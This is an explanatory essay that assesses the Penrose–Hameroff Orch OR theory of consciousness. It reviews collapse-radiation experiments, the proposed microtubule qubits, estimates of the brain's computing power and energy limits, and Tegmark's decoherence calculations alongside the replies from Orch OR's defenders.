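Hameroff and Penrose describe each conscious event in two stages. Superposed tubulins first evolve according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic and algorithmic. When they reach the threshold, they collapse, and the resulting tubulin states influence whether neurons fire. Standard quantum theory makes the choice of states random, but Orch OR allows it to follow "some non-computational new physics". The non-computability is supposed to act only at this step, and nobody has written down a law for how the states are chosen.

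The rule τ ≈ ħ/E_G for collapse times does not supply a source of non-computability. A computer can work out E_G from the two arrangements of mass, and Hameroff and Penrose treat the moment of collapse, in the rule's current form, as random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. A computer with a random number generator could therefore simulate a brain whose superpositions collapsed according to this rule, with random outcomes. Even an experiment that confirmed the rule would not be evidence that anything in the brain is non-computable.

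For Penrose's purposes, the missing law would also have to account for mathematical understanding. Non-computability alone would not be enough, because an endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly be non-computable and still be useless for this. The law would have to favour tubulin states that lead neurons towards true conclusions, and it is hard to see why a law about gravity would do that.

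Hameroff and Penrose explain why physicists would not already have noticed a non-computable influence. In nearly all situations, a superposition becomes entangled with the material around it, meaning that the two share a single quantum state. The surrounding material may then supply most of the mass displacement, so the combined system collapses sooner. This material also adds uncontrollable randomness, which would completely mask any non-computable element in the outcome, so the result would look like ordinary quantum collapse.

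This keeps the proposal consistent with a century of quantum experiments, but it also means those experiments don't support it. It also makes the theory depend heavily on superpositions staying isolated inside the neuron, since one that decohered early would produce only random outcomes.

If an experiment isolated a superposition well enough and found that its outcomes departed from the usual quantum probabilities, that would still not show that the outcomes were non-computable, because for any finite list of results there is a program that reproduces it. To show non-computability, physicists would need a well-tested theory of the outcomes and a proof that no program could calculate the theory's predictions.

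### Searching for radiation from collapse

The most direct test of the collapse rule would be to put a fairly heavy object into a superposition, shield it from its surroundings and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. Penrose and three colleagues proposed this in 2003 for a tiny mirror of about 10^-12 kilograms. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the mirror should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. Experimenters have put single atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but atoms are far too light for this test. They have also superposed vibrations of about 10^16 carbon atoms in diamond, but these superpositions lasted only about 10^-12 seconds. In October 2026 Curceanu and colleagues wrote that a direct test still needed better laboratory techniques.

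Meanwhile, physicists have looked for a side effect of collapse. Diósi turned the rule into a full equation of motion, in which collapse constantly gives particles small random kicks. Charged particles radiate when kicked, so all ordinary matter should emit a faint glow of X-rays and gamma rays. Physicists can look for this glow with a detector, without preparing a superposition.

The predicted brightness of the radiation depends on R0, the size of the region over which each particle's mass is spread. R0 cannot be zero, because E_G would then be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller R0 means faster collapse and more radiation, with the radiation proportional to 1/R0³. Diósi came to treat R0 as an unknown that experiments could constrain. Penrose instead identifies it with the quantum spread in the position of a nucleus, which is about 0.05 × 10^-10 metres in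 a cold germanium crystal.

Donadi and colleagues looked for the radiation with a germanium detector 8 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. They shielded the detector with copper and lead and collected about 62 days of data in 2014 and 2015. They chose energies at which the protons within a nucleus should radiate together, which makes the predicted signal much stronger.

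They counted 576 events and expected 506 from the ordinary radioactivity of the equipment and its surroundings. With Penrose's value of R0, their formula predicts about 140,000 additional events from collapse. Musser (2020), in *One of quantum physics’ greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, gives the prediction as 70,000, which is still far more than they counted. Even if collapse had caused all 70 extra events, R0 would have to be about 0.64 × 10^-10 metres, over 12 times Penrose's value.

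Two later searches have tightened the limit:

| Search | Detector and data | Photon energies | R0 must exceed (95% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, 62 days | 1,000–3,800 keV | 0.54 × 10^-10 m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022, corrected 2023 | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 keV | 0.87 × 10^-10 m |
| XENONnT, 2025 | Liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 keV | 4.5 × 10^-10 m |

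The table gives all three limits in Diósi's convention, following Curceanu and colleagues. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest limit, using a detector built to look for dark matter. At low photon energies, radiation from the negative electrons partly cancels radiation from the positive protons, and this was the first search to account for that. It found no significant excess. The resulting limit is about 90 times Penrose's value for germanium.

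### What the searches rule out

Donadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their result ruled out Penrose's proposal in its present formulation. Several of the same researchers, including Diósi, have since narrowed that conclusion. According to Curceanu and colleagues, the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation of motion with Penrose's value for R0. It did not test the rule τ ≈ ħ/E_G on its own, because the rule predicts no radiation.

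Diósi's equation also remains viable if R0 is large enough, but R0 has an upper limit because a larger value slows collapse. A collapse theory is of little use if visible objects can stay in two places long enough for someone to see it. Aprile and colleagues cite an upper limit of about 10^-7 metres for objects 10 micrometres across, some 200 times their own lower limit. Physicists could also change the random kicks so that they contain fewer high frequencies, which would weaken the radiation, but they would then have to check the changed model against other experiments.

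Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and two colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR in 2022. The count of 2 × 10^10 tubulins treats each nucleus as a compact ball with a radius of 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. If the mass is instead spread over at least 0.54 × 10^-10 metres, shifting it by a nuclear width hardly changes its distribution. E_G therefore falls by roughly the cube of the ratio between these lengths, a factor of about 10^13, so more tubulins are needed. McQueen puts the number at 4 × 10^23. The whole brain contains only about 10^20, according to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022). By the same scaling, the XENONnT limit would raise the number needed by a further factor of nearly 600.

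Derakhshani and colleagues also considered a version in which whole tubulins shift by about 3 nanometres. About 10^12 tubulins would then be enough, but the brain would have to keep them in superposition for 25 milliseconds, which Physics World reports was far beyond anything laboratories had achieved. The researchers judged Orch OR highly implausible if it relies on the simplest collapse model, but thought a more sophisticated model might help it.

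McQueen, a philosopher of physics, accepts that this version of Orch OR is wrong but points out that nobody had advocated it. Hameroff and Penrose never adopted Diósi's equation of motion. McQueen suggests that Orch OR could also use other collapse theories, such as continuous spontaneous localisation, in which random noise causes collapse and gravity need not be involved. Aprile and colleagues have since made that option less attractive by excluding the values originally proposed for the strength and range of the noise in the standard version of continuous spontaneous localisation.

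A further difficulty is independent of radiation. Hameroff and Penrose say that a proper calculation of E_G should account for the quantum spread of the nuclei. If the nuclei in tubulin are spread out about as much as those in cold germanium, and still shift by only a nuclear width, the scaling above gives a requirement of around 10^20 tubulins, roughly all those in the brain. This estimate is rough, and larger shifts would reduce it, but it suggests that the familiar figure of 2 × 10^10 is far too low even by Penrose's own rule.

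### Penrose's reply

When the Gran Sasso result came out, Penrose praised the work but told Musser that it did not really test his version. He had never liked the random kicks, because they could make the universe gain or lose energy. He was working on a new model that "doesn't produce a heating or radiation".

Penrose now accepts that the experiment appears to rule out models with spontaneous heating, and proposes a picture of collapse without heating. He starts from a puzzle in relativity, where observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If a body in a superposition of left and right collapses to the left, one fast-moving observer would find that the right-hand alternative has already disappeared while the left-hand one might still disappear too. The body could then vanish, which is absurd.

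Penrose's solution is that the collapse also determines where the body was before it. If the body collapses to the left, it was on the left from the moment the superposition began. Both alternatives existed until the collapse, but only in what he calls "quantum reality", which no measurement can fully reveal. In "classical reality" the body followed one smooth path. It never jumped, so it received no kick and did not radiate.

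This avoids the conflict with the data. But Penrose presents the picture in words and diagrams, without an equation of motion, and gives no rule for which alternative becomes real. Derakhshani and colleagues counted the lack of a general mathematical model as a weakness of Orch OR. McQueen thinks Penrose could present it as an advantage, since the theories that do have precise equations have had problems with radiation and relativity. That is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, but it leaves very little for experiments to check apart from how long a superposition lasts. In 2020 the physicist Ivette Fuentes, who has worked with Penrose on such tests, told Musser that her team was trying to create clouds of 100 million very cold sodium atoms to put massive objects into superposition directly.

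## Microtubules as the proposed processor, and the operations they would add

According to Orch OR, gravity collapses quantum superpositions in the microtubules of neurons. Before he met Penrose, Hameroff had proposed that microtubules work as molecular computers, an idea he dates to the early 1980s in *Orch OR*, an account on his university's website. That proposal did not depend on quantum superpositions, so it could raise estimates of the brain's computing power enormously even if everything Penrose later added were wrong.

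### How a microtubule would compute

Tubulins stack end to end in columns, and usually 13 columns side by side form the wall of the tube. Each tubulin touches six others, so the wall would look like a honeycomb if it were slit and flattened. Hameroff and Penrose give each tubulin two possible states, which can stand for 0 and 1, though they think a real one might have dozens. Tubulins act on their neighbours through small electric or magnetic forces, so the state of each depends on the states around it.

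This would make the microtubule a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update together, each following the same rule about its neighbours. Even simple rules can create patterns that travel across the grid and collide to form new ones, and with suitable rules a cellular automaton can compute anything a Turing machine can. One of the theory's illustrations, which is based on a model rather than a recording of real tubulins, shows two waves of flipped tubulins meeting and producing a third.

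In the quantum version, a full cycle would run like this:

1. Signals arriving at synapses let calcium into the neuron. The calcium activates an enzyme with six arms, whose spacing matches the tubulin lattice. Each arm may or may not attach a phosphate group to a tubulin, so the enzyme could write six bits at a time.
2. The tubulins become isolated from their surroundings and enter superpositions of their two states.
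3. The superposed tubulins influence their neighbours according to Schrödinger's equation, so the lattice works on many patterns at once. The shared quantum state may spread to other neurons through gap junctions, which are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells.
4. When the superposition reaches the gravitational threshold, it collapses and each tubulin takes a definite state. This is the conscious moment.
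5. The resulting pattern makes the neuron more or less likely to fire. The tubulins become open to input again, and the cycle restarts, perhaps 40 times a second.

Hameroff and Penrose place this processing in the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. Microtubules there are short, point in both directions and form networks with the help of other proteins, whereas those in the long output fibre run parallel. Because neurons do not divide, they never have to take their microtubules apart to separate chromosomes, so the tubes could in principle store information for a long time.

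The last stage matters most for a compute estimate, but the theory explains it least. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals in which the threshold voltage for triggering a spike varied from one spike to the next. They suggest that something inside the neuron, perhaps its microtubules, causes the variation. But the threshold also shifts because the pores that carry a spike's electric current respond to the neuron's recent voltage. Hameroff and Penrose do not set out the steps by which a tubulin's state would shift the threshold. They also mention a slower route, in which tubulin states determine where the protein tau attaches. Tau seems to direct the motor proteins that carry supplies to particular synapses, so this route would affect learning more than the next spike.

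Jack Tuszyński, a physicist who has also worked in support of the theory, asked with colleagues how gravity could influence a protein. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the rule τ ≈ ħ/E_G gives an energy of about 4 × 10^-33 joules. The random thermal energy of a single molecule is about a trillion times greater. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that sets how long the superposition lasts, and that ordinary chemical and electrical forces, not E_G, act on the protein. This reasonably answers the question of timing, but it doesn't explain which state each tubulin ends up in.

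### From protein shapes to spins

The qubit proposed for microtubules has changed several times. In the 1990s it was the shape of tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, one of Hameroff and Penrose's first papers on the theory, describes tubulins whose shapes are coupled to quantum events inside them. A tubulin in superposition would have two shapes at once. Shape was an attractive choice because a change of shape moves many atoms, which gives gravity something to act on, and would affect neighbouring proteins.

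In *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (2013), Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues recall two tests of this version that they had published in 2009. The first, led by the chemist Laura McKemmish, examined the switch. Tubulin changes shape by splitting a phosphate group off GTP, a small molecule that stores chemical energy much as the cell's main fuel, ATP, does. The energy released bends the protein. A qubit has to pass freely back and forth between its states, as a vibration does, but splitting GTP is an irreversible chemical reaction. A tubulin in the wall of a microtubule also can't take up a fresh GTP, because it holds on to the spent molecule until the tubulin comes off the end of the tube.

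Hameroff and Penrose concede that driving synchronised switching with GTP would take far too much energy and produce far too much heat. They also call their early illustrations of large shape changes "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". They say their calculations had always relied on electric dipoles, which are separations of positive and negative charge. The only shape change they now require is a shift of the atomic nuclei by about the width of a nucleus.

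The dipoles are in tubulin's aromatic rings, flat rings of atoms whose outer electrons spread around the whole ring. The rings cluster in oily parts of the protein that keep water out. Their electron clouds constantly fluctuate, and when one becomes briefly lopsided, it makes the next lopsided too, so the two attract through what chemists call the London force. In the revised theory, the rings line up along helical paths around the microtubule, and the dipoles of a whole path can point one way, the other way, or both in superposition. Moving an electron by a nanometre might shift a nearby carbon nucleus by a few millionths of a nanometre, roughly the shift used in the gravitational calculation.

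McKemmish and her co-authors objected that the electrons in a single benzene ring already spread evenly around it, so they have no two positions to switch between. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but answered that London forces always involve at least two rings. In the 2013 comment, Reimers and colleagues make an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that London dipoles are fluctuations, not states. Two rings attract each other because their fluctuations are in step, but the pair has no lasting "up" and "down" arrangements that could hold a 1 or a 0. It is hard to see how adding more rings would create them.

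Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 review also introduces spin, a quantum property that makes an electron or a nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. An electron's spin, measured along any direction, gives one of only two results, so it is a natural qubit. Some nuclear spins can also stay isolated from their surroundings for a long time. But flipping a spin moves hardly any mass, and the collapse rule requires some displacement. Hameroff and Penrose admit that a spin's effect on the positions of nuclei is "less clear" than that of an electric dipole.

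The difficulty applies to more than one candidate qubit. Orch OR needs a qubit that interacts so little with its surroundings that its superposition survives, but that also shifts mass, influences its neighbours and eventually affects whether a neuron fires. Protein shapes would have these effects but lose their superposition too soon, while spins would keep their superposition but not have all of these effects.

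Reimers and colleagues said that nobody could take the theory seriously without an exact description of the qubit's states, a mechanism for entangling them and a way to keep them coherent long enough. They complained that the review did not even name the nuclei whose spins it proposed to use. Hameroff and Penrose responded in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a hostile article from the following year, they described the early single-tubulin qubit as a schematic cartoon, and the helical pathways had been part of the theory since 2002. In the comments below the article, Hameroff argued that the new proposal about beats between fast vibrations meant coherence now had to last only 10^-7 seconds.

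A reader there defended the revisions, arguing that scientists are supposed to adjust a theory when evidence goes against it. They are, but the first version made a definite claim that chemists could test, while its replacement is a list of possibilities that keeps changing. Hameroff now describes dipoles that oscillate about 10^12 times a second among 86 aromatic rings in each tubulin, while *Consciousness and spintronic coherence in microtubules* pursues a version based on spin.

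### Keeping the tubulins in step

The original theory also needed a way to hold vast numbers of tubulins in a single quantum state at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose borrowed a 1968 idea from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains that if a cell keeps feeding energy into a large set of coupled vibrations and the supply exceeds a threshold, the surplus collects in the vibration with the lowest frequency, and the whole molecule oscillates together. The result resembles a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many very cold particles share one quantum state, but it depends on a constant flow of energy instead of cold.

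In the second of the 2009 tests, a group led by the chemist Jeffrey Reimers examined whether this could happen in a microtubule. They modelled the tube as a single line of tubulins and distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of condensation. They concluded that only the weak form, which is not a quantum effect, was possible. *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009) reports that no amount of mechanical energy could produce the coherent form, which would be more likely to need terahertz radiation or a microwave reactor. Reimers and colleagues add that even the non-quantum effects become significant only if parts of the system are hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227 °C) while the rest stays at room temperature. They also found that the condensate would be extremely incoherent, so energy could build up in one vibration without protecting a superposition.

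Hameroff and Penrose answer that a line of tubulins is too simple a model. They cite a simulation of the two-dimensional lattice that produced peaks of vibration where other proteins attach to real microtubules. They also cite measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, who found that single microtubules respond strongly to alternating currents at particular frequencies, and they say these results supersede the simulations. The match between the simulated peaks and the attachment sites is interesting, but it is weak evidence of quantum coherence. The strong response at particular frequencies is also weak evidence, because classical objects such as wine glasses resonate too.

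Fröhlich's effect may still be real in other settings. *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* says that experimental evidence for it has been accumulating in various proteins. Orch OR would need more than this effect, because many molecules can vibrate in step without storing or processing quantum information.

### The wrong lattice, and a drug for gout

Each tubulin has two different halves, alpha and beta, and the columns of a microtubule can line up in two ways. In the A-lattice, each alpha half sits beside a beta half in the next column, and the pattern winds around the tube without a break. In the B-lattice, alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta, except along a seam where the pattern breaks. Proponents of Orch OR favour the A-lattice, whose helical paths repeat every five and every eight tubulins. In 1998 they published twenty predictions, one of which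 was that dendrites in the cortex would contain mostly A-lattice microtubules.

Microtubules from mouse brains turned out to be mainly B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these tubes have several seams, which make about a third of their structure A-like. They also cite preliminary work suggesting that microtubules can switch between the two forms. They add that the A-lattice might be enough even if it is rare and short-lived, and that the B-lattice might also work, though less well. Any of these claims could be true, but a prediction that dendrites contain mostly A-lattice tubes loses its value as a test if a few temporary patches would also be enough.

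They have a better reply to the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, who pointed out that people who take colchicine for gout stay conscious, although the drug stops microtubules from assembling. Colchicine does not cross from the blood into the brain, and neurons do not keep rebuilding their microtubules as other cells do. When experimenters infused colchicine into animals' brains, it caused severe cognitive impairment and apparent loss of consciousness. This answers the objection but does not support the theory, because neurons use microtubules to transport materials and would malfunction without them whether or not microtubules compute.

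### Ten million billion operations in every neuron

For the amount of computing that microtubules might do, Hameroff and Penrose assume that every tubulin is a simple two-state switch that flips ten million times a second:

10^9 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron

They compare this with a conventional count for the entire brain:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 transmissions per second = 10^16 operations per second

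So one neuron would have the capacity that the conventional method gives to the whole brain. With 10^11 neurons, the microtubule total is 10^27 operations per second, ten billion times the top of Carlsmith's range. If each switch counts as one floating point operation, matching that total would take about 10^13 of the V100 processors that Carlsmith uses for comparison. Updating a tubulin from the states of its six neighbours would probably take several operations, which would raise the total further.

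Each factor is uncertain. The earlier paper by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński implies about 10^7 tubulins per neuron, which would reduce the total to 10^25 operations per second. The higher count of 10^20 tubulins in the whole brain is at least physically believable, since they would weigh about 18 grams. The switching rate is much harder to defend. Bandyopadhyay's group reported responses at thousands, millions and billions of cycles per second, and Hameroff's current account goes up to 10^12. If the switching rate could be any of these frequencies, 10^20 tubulins would perform between 10^23 and 10^32 operations per second.

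A bigger problem is that the calculation counts possible changes of state. Hameroff and Penrose call the result a "potential" capacity. A glass of water contains nearly 10^25 molecules, each of which changes orientation about 10^11 times a second, but nobody counts those 10^36 events per second as computing power. For the microtubule figure to belong in an estimate of the brain's computing power, the switches would have to follow rules that do useful computation, and the results would have to affect which neurons fire. A typical neuron fires about once a second or less, so at least 10^16 switches would occur for each spike. That is not impossible, since a computer may run for hours to produce a yes or a no.

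The collapse events in Orch OR would add little to the count. If 2 × 10^10 tubulins settle into definite states 40 times a second, the brain gains 8 × 10^11 bits per second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But this count leaves out the quantum processing before each collapse and the non-computable choice within it, either of which would make the bits hard to reproduce.

### Kurian's estimate for all living matter

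Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, reaches another very large number by a different method. It starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin about the fastest speed at which any physical system can change. If E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, the shortest time in which it can pass from one state to another, completely distinguishable state is

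τ = πħ / 2E

Kurian counts each such change as one operation. The system is a bundle of protein fibres from the cytoskeleton, the cell's internal scaffolding, which includes microtubules. These fibres contain many molecules of tryptophan, an aromatic amino acid. The molecules can share the energy of a single absorbed ultraviolet photon and release it faster than one molecule would alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian derives a maximum of about 10^13 operations per second for each bundle from calculated lifetimes of these shared states and measurements with very short light pulses. The theorem would allow about 10^15 for a photon of that energy. The corresponding figure for a neuron that signals only through spikes is about 10^3.

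Kurian then extends this to all organisms whose cells have nuclei. These organisms contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon. If each cell has a billionth of a gram of carbon and 100 fibres, they could perform around 10^41 operations per second. Kurian puts the maximum over Earth's history at 10^60 operations, though multiplying the stated figures gives closer to 10^59. The corresponding maximum for the observable universe is about 10^120, and Kurian conjectures that life's total is roughly the square root of the universe's.

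At 10^13 operations per second in each of 10^11 neurons, a human brain would perform 10^24 operations per second. This is an upper limit on how often certain molecules could change state under ideal conditions, and it does not measure how much of the brain's work depends on them. Kurian acknowledges that the definition of an operation is broad, since most operations, in living things as elsewhere, consist of particles "computing" their own motion under the laws of physics. By that standard, a falling stone also computes. A simulation can predict where the stone will land without tracking most of what its particles do, and the same may be true of a brain.

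### What the operations would cost in energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which provides a check on all these figures. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing information releases a minimum amount of heat into the surroundings. An AND gate, for example, loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, and that output doesn't show which pair went in. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules.

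The table shows the least power the brain would need if every operation erased one bit.

| Count | Operations per second, whole brain | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional count given by Hameroff and Penrose | 10^16 | 0.00003 watts |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 0.0003 watts |
| Protein fibres, from Kurian's figure per bundle | 10^24 | 3,000 watts |
| Microtubules, 10^7 tubulins per neuron | 10^25 | 30,000 watts |
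| Microtubules, 10^9 tubulins per neuron | 10^27 | 3 million watts |

If each of the 10^20 tubulins in the brain's microtubules erased a bit ten million times a second, together they would need about 150,000 times the brain's power supply. Even if the brain spent all its energy on erasing these bits, each tubulin could erase one only about 70 times a second.

Real molecules rarely get down to Landauer's minimum. *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation*, in Scientific American, reports that a cell comes within a factor of ten of that minimum when it adds an amino acid to a growing protein, and treats this as remarkably efficient. If each switch had used up a molecule of GTP, as in the version that McKemmish and her colleagues criticised, the total power would have been around 50 million watts.

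Kurian calculates a maximum of about 100,000 watts for a whole human brain, allowing for up to ten bits of error per operation. He calls this sustainable because over 30 years it would use only 0.1% of the energy equivalent of the brain's mass. But a brain can't convert its mass into energy. It gets its energy from sugar and oxygen, and 100,000 watts is 5,000 times what they supply. Even if the brain turned all its 20 watts into ultraviolet photons of the kind Kurian describes, it would make about 3 × 10^19 a second, far too few to provide one for each of 10^24 operations.

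Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and in principle it need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible if the machine has room to keep its intermediate results. Evolution under Schrödinger's equation is also reversible, so a quantum computation in microtubules could in principle take any number of steps without releasing the heat that Landauer's limit would otherwise require. Hameroff's original, non-quantum automaton is not automatically exempt, because under most rules two different patterns of tubulins can lead to the same next pattern.

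A reversible computer still needs energy to clear its memory before starting a new problem. In Orch OR, resetting 2 × 10^10 tubulins 40 times a second would take only a few billionths of a watt. Correcting errors would take more. Whenever heat or a stray molecule knocks a tubulin into the wrong state, the error has to be detected and discarded, which uses at least as much energy as erasing a bit. For the brain to perform 10^27 reversible operations per second on 20 watts, such errors could occur in no more than about one operation in 150,000. The tubulins would need enough protection to keep errors that rare inside a warm cell full of moving water and charged particles.

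## How long a quantum state could last inside a neuron

Orch OR needs a superposition of tubulins to survive until gravity collapses it, which takes 25 milliseconds in the version Hameroff and Penrose have used most. A superposition that decoheres sooner gives only random outcomes. Theories that propose ordinary quantum computing in neurons, without gravitational collapse, also need superpositions to last. Published estimates of how long a superposition could last in a microtubule run from 10^-15 seconds to a tenth of a second.

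*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), by the physicist Max Tegmark, contains the calculation that most later authors have responded to. Tegmark compares a system's decoherence time with the time the system takes to do its job, such as firing or passing on a signal. If decoherence is much faster, the system behaves classically.

Tegmark also distinguishes decoherence from friction. When a water molecule hits a drifting speck of dust, it changes the speck's speed only slightly, so slowing the speck down takes many collisions. But a single collision can carry away the information about the speck's position. A large object may therefore lose energy slowly and seem well isolated, yet lose its superpositions almost at once. He suspects that some claims about isolated quantum systems in the brain overlook this difference.

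### A neuron that fires and stays at rest

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, the same ions would be both inside and outside. Tegmark estimates their number as

N = π d L f ε₀ ΔU / (q h)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the neuron's output fibre (10 micrometres and 10 centimetres), and f is the fraction of its surface that is uninsulated (0.001). ΔU is the change in voltage (0.1 volts), h is the membrane's thickness (8 nanometres), q is the charge of one ion (1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs), and ε₀ is the electric constant (8.85 × 10^-12 farads per metre). These values give about 2 million ions, or roughly 10^6.

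Each ion would have to be in two places about 10 nanometres apart while water molecules constantly hit it. At body temperature, a water molecule has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so much shorter than 10 nanometres that the way a single molecule bounces off reveals which side of the membrane the ion was on. A single ion's superposition would last around 10^-14 seconds. With a million ions in the same superposition, a collision with any one of them destroys it, so the time falls to about 10^-20 seconds. Collisions with other ions give a similar figure, and the electric forces from nearby ions give 10^-19 seconds.

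A neuron takes 10^-4 to 10^-3 seconds to fire, at least 10^15 times longer than any of these figures. No plausible change to the neuron's size would make up that difference. Hagan and colleagues, who defend Orch OR, agree that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, and say that no current quantum theory of the brain relies on them.

An estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore treat each spike as a classical event. Tegmark accepts that quantum effects may leave some randomness in the brain's behaviour, which a simulation can easily imitate.

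### A kink in two places

For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which each tubulin has an electric dipole along the length of the tube. The dipoles point one way in one stretch and the opposite way in the next. The boundary between the two stretches, called a kink, can travel along the tube at more than a metre per second. In this model, the kink has a net charge of about 940 elementary charges, because each of the tube's 13 columns contributes 18 calcium ions with two charges each, and reversing the dipoles doubles the effect.

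Suppose that the kink is in two places at once. An ion in the surrounding fluid feels a different force for each position of the kink, so its motion comes to carry information about where the kink is. The decoherence time is roughly

τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

The symbols are:

- a, the distance from the kink to the ion
- s, the distance between the kink's two positions
- m, the mass of the ion (3.8 × 10^-26 kilograms for sodium)
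- k, Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin)
- T, the temperature (310 kelvin)
- N, the number of elementary charges in the kink (about 10^3)
- g, the Coulomb constant, which sets the strength of electric forces (9 × 10^9 newton metres² per coulomb²)
- q, the elementary charge (1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs)

The a³ appears because the effect depends on how much the force varies across the small region where the ion might be, just as tides depend on how much the Moon's pull varies across the Earth.

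Tegmark takes both distances to be about the diameter of a microtubule, D = 24 nanometres, so the formula becomes

τ ≈ D² √(mkT) / (N g q²)

D² is 5.8 × 10^-16, √(mkT) is 1.3 × 10^-23 and N g q² is 2.3 × 10^-25, all in standard units. The result is 3 × 10^-14 seconds, which he gives to the nearest power of ten as 10^-13.

The kink would take about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to travel along a short microtubule, millions of times longer than Tegmark's estimate of how long its quantum state would last. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Physics World's *The brain is ‘classical’* (1999) reported that Penrose's theory needed coherence to last for at least a second, which is 10^13 times Tegmark's estimate.

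Several of his simplifications make the estimated time too long. He counts only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are only slightly further away, and he leaves out collisions with water. He also ignores screening, the tendency of ions to gather around a charge and cancel its effect at a distance, because the closest ions, which do the screening, also cause most of the decoherence.

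### The reply from the defenders of Orch OR

Hagan and colleagues object that a kink in superposition is not their model. The kink comes from an older, classical theory of how energy might travel along microtubules, and nobody had proposed that it exists in two places at once. In Orch OR, the superposition is between two states of individual tubulins. The objection to the choice of model is fair, but those tubulins are surrounded by the same water and ions.

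They therefore keep Tegmark's method and change what goes into it. The nearest ion is 14 nanometres from the centre of the tube, they say, because the tube's radius is 12 nanometres and ions in the fluid are about 2 nanometres apart. They replace the charge of the kink with the dipole of a tubulin, because screening cancels most of a charge's effect within about a nanometre. A computer model gave tubulin a dipole of 1,714 debye, of which 337 points along the tube. (One debye is 3.3 × 10^-30 coulomb metres.)

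They also accuse Tegmark of confusing the units of dipole and charge. That objection is weaker, because a dipole per unit length has the units of charge, and a boundary between opposite dipoles carries a net charge.

Next, they allow for the way water and protein weaken electric forces, by a factor called the dielectric constant, ε. It can be as high as 80 for water, and they use 10. Finally, they reduce the separation s from 24 nanometres to a few femtometres, or millionths of a nanometre. This is the distance by which the theory says atomic nuclei shift. Their formula is

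τ ≈ ε a⁴ √(mkT) / (3 g q p s)

where p is the dipole of 337 debye. They report a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

Neither paper shows how much each change contributes. The figures below are recalculated from the two formulas, with each change added to the earlier ones. The last row uses 5 femtometres, the diameter of a carbon nucleus in the theory.

| Change | Decoherence time |
|---|---|
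| Tegmark's formula and inputs | 3 × 10^-14 seconds |
| Nearest ion at 14 nanometres | 6 × 10^-15 seconds |
| Dipole instead of charge | 4 × 10^-12 seconds |
| Dielectric constant of 10 | 4 × 10^-11 seconds |
| Separation of 5 femtometres | 2 × 10^-4 seconds |

The changes to the dipole and the dielectric constant together make the superposition last nearly 7,000 times longer, and the smaller separation multiplies that by about 5 million. Without the smaller separation, the superposition would last 4 × 10^-11 seconds, hundreds of millions of times too short for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds.

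### Which separation the surroundings respond to

The femtometre figure comes from the gravitational part of Orch OR, where the displacement of mass sets the collapse time τ ≈ ħ/E_G. But decoherence in a cell comes mainly from electric forces, so it depends on how far charge moves.

If the two states of a tubulin differed only by a shift of a few femtometres in all its atoms, the electric field outside it would hardly change, and the superposition might last quite a long time. However, neighbouring tubulins would not respond to the difference, and the theory requires tubulins to influence one another through their dipoles. Any electric difference large enough to affect a neighbouring tubulin can also affect a nearby ion.

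In the theory, charge moves much further than a few femtometres. Hagan and colleagues describe tubulin's shape as coupled to an electron in an oily pocket of the protein. In the 2014 version, moving an electron by about a nanometre shifts nearby nuclei by femtometres, so the appropriate separation for calculating decoherence is the nanometre that the electron moves. With a single elementary charge, a separation of 1 nanometre and a dielectric constant of 10, Tegmark's approach gives a decoherence time of about 1.5 × 10^-9 seconds for an ion 14 nanometres away. Tubulin is in the wall of the tube, not at its centre, so the nearest ion could easily be only 4 nanometres away, which would reduce the time to about 4 × 10^-11 seconds.

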